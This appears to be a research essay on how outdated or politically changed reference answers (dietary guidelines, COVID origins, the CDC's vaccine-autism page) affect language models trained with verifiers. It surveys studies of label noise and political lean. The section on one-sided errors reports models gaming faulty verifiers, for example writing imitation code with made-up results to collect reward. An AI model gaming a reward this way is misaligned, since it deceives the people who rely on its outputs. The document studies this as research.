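The table shows what labels a developer would have stored by following recent editions on three questions.

| Edition | Limit cholesterol to 300 mg a day? | Keep saturated fat below 10% of calories? | Choose low-fat dairy over full-fat? |
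|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 and 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2015–2020 and 2020–2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2025–2030 | No | Yes | No |

The dietary guidelines changed their advice on cholesterol because of evidence. Feeding studies had found that for most people, cholesterol in food raises blood cholesterol much less than saturated fat does. In 2015 the government's expert advisory committee reported "no appreciable relationship" between cholesterol in food and cholesterol in the blood, and said that people did not need to worry about eating too much of it. The next edition of the guidelines dropped the 300-milligram limit.

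Even this change was less clear than it looks in the table. The 2010 edition kept the limit but also stated that an egg a day did not raise the risk of heart disease in healthy people, so it would have supported answering "no" to the question about eggs five years before the limit was dropped. The 2015–2020 edition dropped the number but still advised people to eat as little cholesterol as possible within a healthy diet, so labeling "people should limit cholesterol" as "false" would have misrepresented that advice. In 2019 a pooled analysis of six American population studies linked eggs to more heart disease, and the following year another large analysis found no link at up to one egg a day.

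The change on dairy had more to do with who wrote the guidelines. In December 2024 an advisory committee appointed under President Biden recommended keeping the low-fat advice and getting more protein from beans and lentils. The Trump administration set aside much of the committee's report and commissioned its own scientific review. Some contributors to that review had financial ties to the beef and dairy industries. In January 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced an end to the government's "war on saturated fats" and presented guidelines that recommended full-fat dairy and gave meat a more prominent place.

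Some evidence supported the new advice, since population studies have not consistently linked full-fat dairy to heart disease. But the earlier committee had seen most of the same studies and reached a different judgement. When a label changes within about a year and the evidence has hardly changed, a developer should suspect that the label changed because different people wrote the advice.

Despite Kennedy's announcement, the limit on saturated fat stayed at 10% of calories, or about 22 grams a day on a 2,000-calorie diet. The guidelines also recommend three servings of dairy, and three cups of whole milk contain about 13 grams. A model trained on both pieces of advice as separate facts could repeat each correctly without mentioning that together they leave little room for butter and beef.

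### The origin of SARS-CoV-2 since 2020

Official positions on the origin of SARS-CoV-2 have changed several times, but no one has established either a natural or a laboratory origin, so calling any of these changes a reversal would be misleading.

Some scientists were very confident at first. In February 2020, 27 of them signed a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. The journal later published a fuller account of one organiser's links to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the dispute. In March, *Nature Medicine* published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", whose five authors wrote that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. Private messages that a congressional committee released in 2023 show that some of them took such scenarios seriously while drafting the paper. They replied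 that they had changed their minds as evidence came in, and an article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2025) shows that they still favour an animal origin.

A joint mission of international and Chinese experts visited Wuhan in early 2021. It concluded that the COVID-19 virus had probably passed from one animal to another before reaching people, and called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely. Governments soon objected that the investigators had lacked access to complete data, as National Geographic reported at the time.

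US intelligence agencies were divided over the origin of COVID-19 from the beginning. The *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released in August 2021, describes both natural exposure and a laboratory incident as plausible. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure with low confidence, the FBI favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three agencies chose neither. The Energy Department moved to a laboratory origin in 2023, with low confidence. That June, according to ThePrint's *No direct evidence linking Covid-19 and 'incident' at China's Wuhan lab*, another ODNI report found no direct evidence of an incident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that caused the pandemic, but did not rule one out.

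In January 2025 the CIA joined the agencies favouring a laboratory origin for COVID. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reports that the agency had low confidence in this view and did not base it on new intelligence. An internal memo from the same month shows that four agencies and the council still favoured a natural origin. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the memo through a lawsuit and describes it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. In April 2025 the White House published *Lab Leak*, a web page that presents a laboratory leak as the true origin.

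Two months later, an advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) reached a more cautious conclusion. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) calls spread from animals the best-supported hypothesis but describes the origin as unresolved. The closest known bat viruses are too distantly related to be the direct source, and nobody has traced the animals sold at Wuhan's Huanan market back to their farms. China had not provided laboratory staff's health records or documents about laboratory safety, so the group could neither prove nor rule out an accident. It found no scientific evidence to favour deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural evolution. Three members asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth resigned. In *COVID's origins*, a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, 23 of the group's 27 original members repeated that they could not be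 certain without more data.

The dispute has since become more political. In June 2026 the US intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, released hundreds of documents. The accompanying statement, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treats a laboratory leak as established and accuses Anthony Fauci, a former head of infectious disease research, of suppressing it. One of the documents, a 2020 assessment of the Wuhan institute, found that the institute had the capabilities and research activities needed for a leak but did not conclude that one had occurred, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*.

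Most virologists remain unpersuaded that the virus came from a laboratory. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes studies that found that the earliest known cases clustered around the market, and that genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals were in the same part of it. Michael Worobey, who worked on those studies, put the chance of such a pattern after a laboratory leak at 1 in 10,000. But no one has found an infected animal from the market, and some relevant records are still secret. In November 2026 a retired CIA officer challenged ODNI's claim that it could not release more of them (Kamb, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, 2026).

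A developer who insisted on a true-or-false label for "SARS-CoV-2 came from a laboratory" would have had these choices.

| Date | Authority the developer followed | Stored label |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | *Nature Medicine* paper | False |
| March 2021 | International mission to Wuhan | False |
| August 2021 | Most US agencies that took a side | False |
| August 2021 | FBI | True |
| June 2023 | Most US agencies that took a side | False |
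| January 2025 | CIA | True |
| January 2025 | Most US agencies that took a side | False |
| April 2025 | White House | True |
| June 2025 | WHO advisory group's best-supported hypothesis | False |
| June 2026 | ODNI | True |

Twice in the table, the label depends on which part of one government the developer chose. Rounding also leaves out the CIA's low confidence and the WHO group's statement that the matter was inconclusive. "Contested" would have been defensible on every date. A graded label, such as the 2024 expert survey's average of 21% for an accident, would have needed only small adjustments.

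### How models handle superseded answers

Vladika and colleagues tested eight language models, without search, on the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. The team concludes that all eight have memorised a good deal of outdated medicine, but with only three possible verdicts, random guessing would have picked the outdated one a third of the time. Six of the models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, by less than five points on the F1 measure, while Llama 3.3 matched the new ones better by seven points. The models did poorly against both sets, so the main finding is that they hadn't learned these reviews well.

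A later test gives stronger evidence. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, collected successive versions of clinical guidelines from the same organisations and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about what had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible wrong answers that appeared in neither version, and "I don't know".

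| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

The remaining responses were invalid. When GPT-5 chose one of the three wrong recommendations, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Some of the invented answers may have been easier to dismiss, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model had learned the old advice. GPT-4o gave the outdated answer half as often as GPT-5, mainly because it declined to answer far more questions. Training that discourages models from declining to answer could therefore lead them to give more outdated advice as well as more current advice.

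Guan and colleagues then asked the models what a guideline had recommended in an earlier year. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of the models' accuracy on current recommendations. The models often gave an old recommendation by mistake but couldn't identify when it had applied. Accuracy on current guidelines also declined gradually for more recent ones, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because newer guidelines appear less often in the training text.

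Vladika and colleagues found direct evidence of this pattern in the public training data of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The titles of older Cochrane reviews appeared more often than those of newer ones because websites and later papers had had more time to mention them. When a new review correctly overturns an old conclusion, the training data therefore still contains many copies of the old one.

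Retracted papers are a clearer case, because the journal has formally withdrawn the evidence. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether a soy label affects how people judge food's taste. It recommended a study by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell food researcher, as "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. They also asked about TIGIT, a protein that regulates the immune system, and ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that its journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data.

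Two chosen examples cannot show how often this happens. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and also asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools designed for researchers did not get all five right for any paper. In their topic overviews, the tools included between 2 and 8 of the 15 retracted papers without a warning.

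The marking was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" instead of retracted counted as wrong. The test also included the ten most cited retracted papers, which the models had probably seen many favourable references to, although corrections matter most for those papers.

### Keeping reference answers up to date

A developer can't rely on complaints to find outdated labels, because a verifier penalises the answers that would reveal them. Of the five kinds of remedy available, only retraining is already routine.

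Each reference answer could be stored with its date, the organisation behind it, and the studies it relies on. Where possible, it is even better to include the date in the question. The advice that "people should eat less than 300 milligrams of cholesterol" lasted only until the next edition of the US guidelines, but it will always be true that the 2010 guidelines set that limit. The Scientist AI proposal described earlier would store claims in roughly this way.

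In 2022 Bhuwan Dhingra and colleagues added the year to news text while training a language model, which helped it learn facts that had changed over time. Adding dates and sources to the reference answers that verifiers use is still largely a proposal. Doing so would also help correct the weakness that Guan and colleagues found, because a model can't learn when advice applied if its labels have no dates.

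A label could have an expiry date, after which the verifier stops using it until someone rechecks it. How long a label should last depends on how fast its field changes. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues reported in 2007 that half of the 100 systematic reviews they followed had needed updating within 5.5 years. Poynard's team estimated that half of the conclusions about liver disease would still be true after 45 years.

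If a field's labels fail at a constant rate and half fail within h years, the time until a tenth have failed is:

t = h × log₂(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.15h

To keep no more than a tenth of the labels out of date, a developer would recheck them after about ten months in the first case and about seven years in the second. The intervals differ partly because the two cases define "out of date" differently, since a review can need updating while its conclusion is still true. Labels for arithmetic need no expiry date. Dataset builders already leave out some questions whose answers change, as the HalluLens criteria do, but expiry dates for training labels are only a proposal.

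Some medical panels now publish "living guidelines", which they revise whenever important evidence arrives instead of waiting several years. The WHO's living guideline on Covid-19 drugs advised against remdesivir for hospital patients in November 2020. In April 2022, after a new trial, it recommended the drug for patients with milder disease who were at high risk. A program could read each revision and flag the labels that depend on it. The program would have to check which patients each recommendation covers, because otherwise it would record the 2022 advice as a reversal when it applies to a different group.

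Doctors already use living guidelines, but using them to update training labels is still a proposal. Living guidelines also offer little protection when a guideline's authors are replaced. For example, a developer whose labels were linked to the US dietary guidelines would have received the new advice on dairy automatically.

Retraction Watch maintains a public database of retracted research. A developer could check the studies behind each label against it every night. Labenbacher and colleagues call for AI research tools to include checks of this kind, but using them for training labels is also only a proposal.

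A retraction should prompt a review of the label, not automatically reverse it. If a journal withdraws a study for falsified data, the study no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A feed of retractions also misses most outdated knowledge. For example, trials led doctors to abandon compression stockings after strokes, but did not require any journal to retract the earlier research.

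Correcting a stored label does not change a model already trained on it. Developers regularly train new models on newer data, but they do so on their own schedule, and the updates may take months to reach users. Researchers have also edited single facts inside trained models, but these edits often fail to carry over to related facts. A model edited to state that the dietary cholesterol limit has been dropped might still advise someone to throw away egg yolks. Vladika and colleagues list editing and "unlearning" as directions for future work but did not test them on their medical questions.

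Search supplies newer evidence with the question and leaves the model unchanged. Adding the summary of the first paper from PubMed, a medical database, raised the scores of five models by 3 to 16 points. In tests by Guan and colleagues, more elaborate search tools had effects on accuracy ranging from a 3-point loss to a 14-point gain. A model can find the right guideline and still answer from what it learned in training, so search works best when the stored labels have not trained it to give the old answer with certainty.

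## What wrong or one-sided labels do to a trained model

Any large training set will contain some wrong reference answers, because advice goes out of date and people misread their sources. Developers can tolerate these errors if they cancel out during training, but if the model learns them, whoever supplies the labels also shapes what the model tells users. Which of these happens depends heavily on whether the errors follow a pattern.

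### Random and systematic errors

Let r be the reward that an answer deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a faulty verifier flips that reward with probability e, independently each time it scores an answer. The average reward is then:

(1 − e)r + e(1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e)r

Suppose each answer is scored 0 or 1, and each score has a probability e of being wrong at random. A correct answer then averages 1 − e points and a wrong one averages e, so the correct answer averages more as long as e is below one half. If e is 0.2, a correct answer scored 100 times gets about 80 points and a wrong one about 20. Chance will rarely move either total by more than 10 points, so the errors are very unlikely to change which answer scores higher.

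Suppose a model is trained on 100 yes-or-no questions about nutrition, 20 of them about eggs. If the verifier flips a fifth of its scores at random, the true answer still gets a higher reward on average for every question. If the verifier compares answers perfectly but all 20 stored answers about eggs are wrong, it gives the false answer a reward of 1 and the true answer 0 on each of those 20 questions.

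| Source of error | Questions | Average reward for the truth | Average reward for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | All 100 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wrong egg labels | 80 on other foods | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong egg labels | 20 on eggs | 0 | 1 |

An audit that reported only the overall error rate would find 20% in both cases. Further training helps against random flips because it gives the model more scores to average over, but with the wrong egg labels it increases the model's confidence in the 20 false claims.

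Twenty wrong labels scattered over unrelated subjects could also teach the model 20 false answers, if it were trained on the same questions often enough. But correct labels on similar questions would counteract each of them. The wrong labels on eggs all reinforce one another, so the model could learn a general falsehood and apply it to egg questions that weren't in its training data.

Real verifiers seldom err equally in both directions. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe a more general version of the formula, in which this quantity replaces 1 − 2e:

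J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

In one study, a language model checking mathematics answers accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. That gives a J of about 0.5, so a model trained on its verdicts should still learn, but at roughly half speed. A negative J trains a model towards wrong answers. J is −1 on the twenty mislabelled egg questions and +1 on the other eighty, which averages to 0.6. Random flips give the same average, so it doesn't reveal the negative J on the egg questions.

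### Training with cheap verifiers

Some of the most reassuring results come from *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), which used medical tasks from HealthBench and legal and financial tasks from PRBench. Each task has a rubric with an average of 11 to 18 weighted criteria. The verifier decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted total.

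The team screened 52 language models as verifiers, picked 12, and used them to train small Qwen3 models. Three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then graded the trained models on tasks kept out of training. The same three models' judgments were also the standard for measuring each verifier's accuracy. The table shows some results on difficult medical tasks, with agreement given as an F1 score.

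| Verifier used in training | Agreement with the graders | Score of the 8B model | Score of the 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Agreement only roughly predicted how well a verifier would train a model. Gemma 4 26B was among the best choices. Across the three fields, models trained with it scored on average within one point (out of 100) of those trained with the best verifier in each comparison. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with it cost about $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. The team did not train any model with the three expensive graders, so the study did not test whether those graders would have produced better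 models.

Weak verifiers could also make models worse. The smallest model trained with LFM2 24B as the verifier ended up giving answers about one token long (a word or part of one). Qwen3 8B agreed with the graders fairly often, yet models trained with it scored worse than they had before training. Plesner and colleagues could not explain why.

The three graders may also share mistakes. They were unanimous on 81.5% of criteria in one sample, but Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes. A bigger limitation for contested questions is that every verifier used the same rubrics. If a rubric rewarded advice to avoid eggs, an accurate verifier and the final graders would reward that advice too. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the effects of applying rubrics carelessly, but very little about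 the effects of rubrics that are wrong.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested random errors more directly, on 374 short programming problems. Each time a problem came up in training, they made a new random draw, with a set probability, to decide whether to reverse all its test results. A Qwen3 model trained without errors scored 0.890. The average score stayed within one point of that at error rates up to 20%, was about two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially from 40% upwards. Given the variation between runs, the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points, but the pattern is close to what the formula predicts.

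The researchers point out that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots. A wrong reference answer is such a blind spot, because it stays wrong in the same way each time the question appears.

### Training on wrong answer keys

Studies that put the errors in the stored answers have found more harm. Earlier researchers reported that a mathematics model improved almost as much when trained with only wrong answers as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong answers and found that about 16% were right. After they removed these, 12,769 problems remained, each with a wrong answer that the model itself had once given.

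A model trained on this cleaned set of errors scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points below one trained on correct answers, across three sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When a tenth of the labels were wrong, scores fell by an average of 1.5 points.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of errors already present in a dataset. They took 600 examples from BIRD, which pairs plain-English questions with database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correcting. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. This held for models ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters. A method designed to correct for random errors did not reliably help.

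A model trained only on wrong mathematics answers did not do much worse, perhaps partly because a wrong label in mathematics rewards just one of countless wrong answers. When none of the model's attempts matches that answer, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing. But a yes-or-no question about eggs has only one wrong answer, so a wrong label rewards the model whenever it answers incorrectly.

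The effect of wrong labels also depends on where the errors come from. These wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them, and during training it earned about two and a half times as much reward as it did with correct labels. It also stopped exploring alternatives sooner. An outdated label that repeats a popular belief should be similarly easy to learn, because that belief already appears many times in the model's training text. A label that contradicts nearly all of that text would probably have less effect.

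Training with verifiable rewards may also make a model state its errors more firmly. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, which had much more of this training. V3 left 480 questions in a factual quiz unanswered, while R1 left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), so the training helped. But a model that rarely declines to answer will rarely hedge a falsehood it learned from its labels.

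### Errors that lean one way

The clearest experiments on systematic error are in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always check the answer. With an accurate verifier, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random verifier errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy.

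Egashira and colleagues then gave the verifier specific faults. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Faults that rewarded wrong answers did more lasting damage. A verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" left one model stuck at 64.3% correct, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python" instead, the model began writing imitation computer code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

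The fault most relevant to one-sided labels was a tolerance for near misses. When the verifier accepted answers that were somewhat too high or too low, the models stopped improving beyond a certain point. The team then halved the range, so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. Fewer wrong answers qualified at the start, but the models ended up worse. An institution that makes few mistakes, but always in the same direction, could do similar harm, although the experiment used decimal answers and is only an analogy for subjects like dietary advice.

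None of these experiments concentrated wrong labels in one topic or viewpoint, and Gupta and Joshi's survey describes no such test. Egashira and colleagues consider a verifier that rejects every answer in one subject and reason that the model would learn nothing in that subject, but they did not run the experiment. An institution's wrong labels would be worse, because they reward a false answer instead of rewarding nothing.

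The apparent disagreement between these studies therefore comes largely from their testing different kinds of error.

| Study | Kind of error | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Random, drawn afresh each time | Small up to a rate of about 30% |
| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* | Natural marking errors, same rubrics | Usually small, but severe with some verifiers |
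| Zhu and Kang | Fixed wrong answers | Losses of about 6 to 12 points with real errors |
| Egashira and colleagues | A consistent fault in the verifier | Anything from a delay to total collapse |

The harm from wrong labels depends partly on the model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model lost about four points when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, while a Llama model's performance collapsed at 30%. In another, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the reason, but the Qwen model may have memorised many of the test problems, since it could often complete them from a fragment.

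Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Their results are a weak basis for assuming that wrong health labels would do little harm in other models.

### Truth labels and political lean

Labels can also affect answers on subjects they don't mention. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then checked whether those models also scored one side's political statements higher. These reward models work like preference models but learn from pairs of true and false answers instead of people's choices.

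The pairs came from four sources:

- TruthfulQA, whose questions cover many subjects and tempt models into false answers
- FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini generated

Fulay and colleagues started from Pythia, an older open model, in three sizes: 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They paired every size with all four datasets and trained each of the 12 combinations five times on different portions of the data.

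For the political test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. Three publicly available preference models trained on ordinary human comparisons also leaned left.

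The researchers also estimated the lean by topic. Adding each topic's figure to the general effect gives these average leads for the left-leaning statement in the truth-trained models. A negative number means the right-leaning statement scored higher.

| Topic | Lead for the left-leaning statement |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.12 |
| Renewable energy | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.10 |
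| Climate change | 0.07 |
| Healthcare | −0.02 |
| Taxation | −0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.15 |

These gaps are small, since a lead of 0.23 under the Bradley–Terry formula means choosing the left-leaning statement about 56% of the time. But training can enlarge a small gap, as Shapira and colleagues showed for sycophancy. If a model starts out equally likely to give either statement, their formula raises the left-leaning one to 56% when β (the strength of training) is 1, and to 91% when β is 10. Fulay and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the scoring models they studied, so these figures don't show how large the final effect would be.

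The researchers made two checks for faults in the training data. First, they searched for political content with a list of keywords and read the items it flagged. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets was political, including 35 SciQ questions about climate change. They removed these items before training the models whose results appear here. A second search with GPT-3.5 also found very little.

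The other check was whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model might penalise the word and appear to have a political lean. The team trained a very simple classifier that used only runs of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for the facts that GPT-4 and Gemini had generated, so style may well explain that result. For the other three datasets, its results showed no clear relation to the lean.

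### Where the lean could come from

Biased datasets could still explain the result, though these checks make that less likely. A classifier limited to three-word sequences would miss differences in tone or argument. The test statements may also have been uneven. When the team asked a small Google model to classify them, it gave left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal, but right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge they cannot entirely rule out a systematic difference in how GPT-3.5 wrote for each side.

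Another possible explanation is that the facts favour one side on some issues, but this fits the pattern of topics badly. A model trained to prefer truth should prefer a statement that accepts the human cause of climate change to one that denies it, and removing that preference would make the model less accurate. Yet the largest lead was on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, and the lead on climate change was less than a third as large. Many of the test statements also mix factual claims with value judgements, so the study cannot show how much of any lead the facts would justify.

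The lean could also come from what the models learned before anyone gave them truth labels. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the training data it examined, and that models' positions tend to follow those in their data. But the count also depends on debatable labels. The instructions for the model that classified the documents listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term, although it is the tax's ordinary legal name.

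Two studies suggest that models' political lean comes at least partly from post-training, rather than solely from the text they are first trained on. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 from before and after post-training. The earlier versions mostly gave answers near the American political centre, while the later ones answered much like strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found little overall lean before post-training and a shift to the left afterwards.

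The findings are compatible if the earlier versions had learned an association that their answers did not yet show. A model that imitates every kind of source may give answers that average out near the political centre, and still have learned that certain political statements tend to appear alongside careful, accurate writing. Training it to prefer accurate statements could then make it favour those political statements too. This would explain why training on datasets with almost no political content made models lean to one side on questions of value, and why larger models, which pick up more such associations, usually leaned further. This is the most plausible explanation, but Fulay and colleagues did not test it and leave the cause open.

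It is also unclear whether the truth labels caused the Pythia models' lean to the left. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training changed models' scores on a political questionnaire, but the political content of the training data made no difference. Perhaps almost any further training would have moved the Pythia models. A simple control would train them on the same pairs with the labels reversed, so that they preferred falsehoods. If the lean then switched to the right, the truth labels would be responsible.

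The later studies mostly question chatbots about politics, which measures the combined effect of everything the developers did. None of them trains a new scorer on truth labels alone, so they do not replicate the work of Fulay and colleagues on current models. They also disagree about the effect of model size. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. *Only a Little to the Left* found that size had little effect. Pythia is small and old by the standards of 2026, so a new model might not show the same lean or the same pattern of topics.

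### Changing one institution's labels

None of the studies described here trained a model on one institution's labels and then changed those labels, which would be the experiment most relevant to reference answers. The US dietary guidelines would suit this experiment well because the 2020–2025 and 2025–2030 editions give the same advice on saturated fat but different advice on dairy.

Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same nutrition questions, using labels from a different edition for each. A third copy would get the older labels with the same number of changes, chosen at random from all the questions. The researchers would then ask all three copies about foods left out of the training questions, about vaccines, and about political subjects such as taxation. If the first two copies differed only on dairy, a disputed label would do limited damage. If they also differed on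 whether to trust health agencies, a few changed labels would have affected the model's answers far beyond the subject they covered.

The first copy could then be trained further on the newer labels. Its answers on dairy should change when a question is worded like the training questions, but the old advice might return when someone asks for a week's menu. Repeating the experiment with 5, 20 and 80 changed labels would show how many are needed to change the model's other answers. These experiments would not require a large company's budget, since Plesner and colleagues' training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters each took about 12 to 24 hours of processor time.

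## Political control of reference answers and safeguards against it

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, had long told the public that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025 it changed its answer and now treats the question as open, although this question is far more settled than the one about full-fat dairy. Any developer who took reference answers on vaccines from the CDC would have had to follow the change or find another source.

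### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

According to Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025), the CDC used to write that studies had shown "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism". On 19 November it replaced this with a statement that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it.

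The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. According to the footnote, the heading remained because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a doctor. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had needed Cassidy's vote to become health secretary and had promised him that the statement would stay.

No new finding prompted the change to the CDC's website about autism and vaccines. Kennedy told the *New York Times* that he had directed it himself (Swenson, 2025, *Kennedy admits that he personally ordered CDC to update website*). Former CDC leaders and current officials said that the agency's career staff had no part in it (FactCheck.org, *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*). The health department's spokesman defended the new text as "gold standard, evidence-based science" (Axios, 2025).

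The department's argument appears in Fierce Pharma's *CDC updates website to say vaccines may cause autism without new evidence*, which quotes the CDC's new claim that no studies show that the seven vaccines given in a baby's first year do not cause autism. Researchers have not tested every one of these vaccines separately, but they have tested the suspected causes, including a mercury-based preservative, aluminium, and the number of vaccine ingredients, and found no link. No study can prove that an effect is zero, so requiring such proof would leave almost every safety question open.

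The CDC also relied on weak evidence and misread stronger evidence. It cited a 2014 study that compared national trends in autism and vaccine aluminium, without data on individual children. A Danish study from July 2025 used the records of more than 1.2 million children and found no association, but the CDC picked out two of its supplementary results to suggest otherwise. The study's secondary analyses made over 540 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 27 would look significant by chance if aluminium had no effect.

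Eight days after the change, a WHO committee met to review 31 studies published since 2010. UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that the committee again found no causal link between the two. The American Academy of Pediatrics counts 40 high-quality studies since 1998, from seven countries and covering 5.6 million people, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. Miller's conditions favour this kind of agreement among many separate teams.

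The CDC had revised its statement again by July 2026, when Cassidy said he would support Erica Schwartz, President Trump's nominee to lead the agency. But Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the updated website still described the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based. In August Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for the rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link.

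### How a verifier would have followed the change

Suppose that each time a model answers "Do vaccines cause autism?", a verifier looks up the CDC's page on the question and gives a score of 1 to any answer that agrees with the main text.

| Model's answer | Score on 18 November 2025 | Score on 20 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 1 | 0 |
| "The evidence does not settle this" | 0 | 1 |
| "Yes" | 0 | 0 |

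Nobody at the developer would have had to change the verifier or even know about the new page. If the verifier had retrieved only the old heading, it would have kept rewarding "no", so the score could depend on which passage the search step returned.

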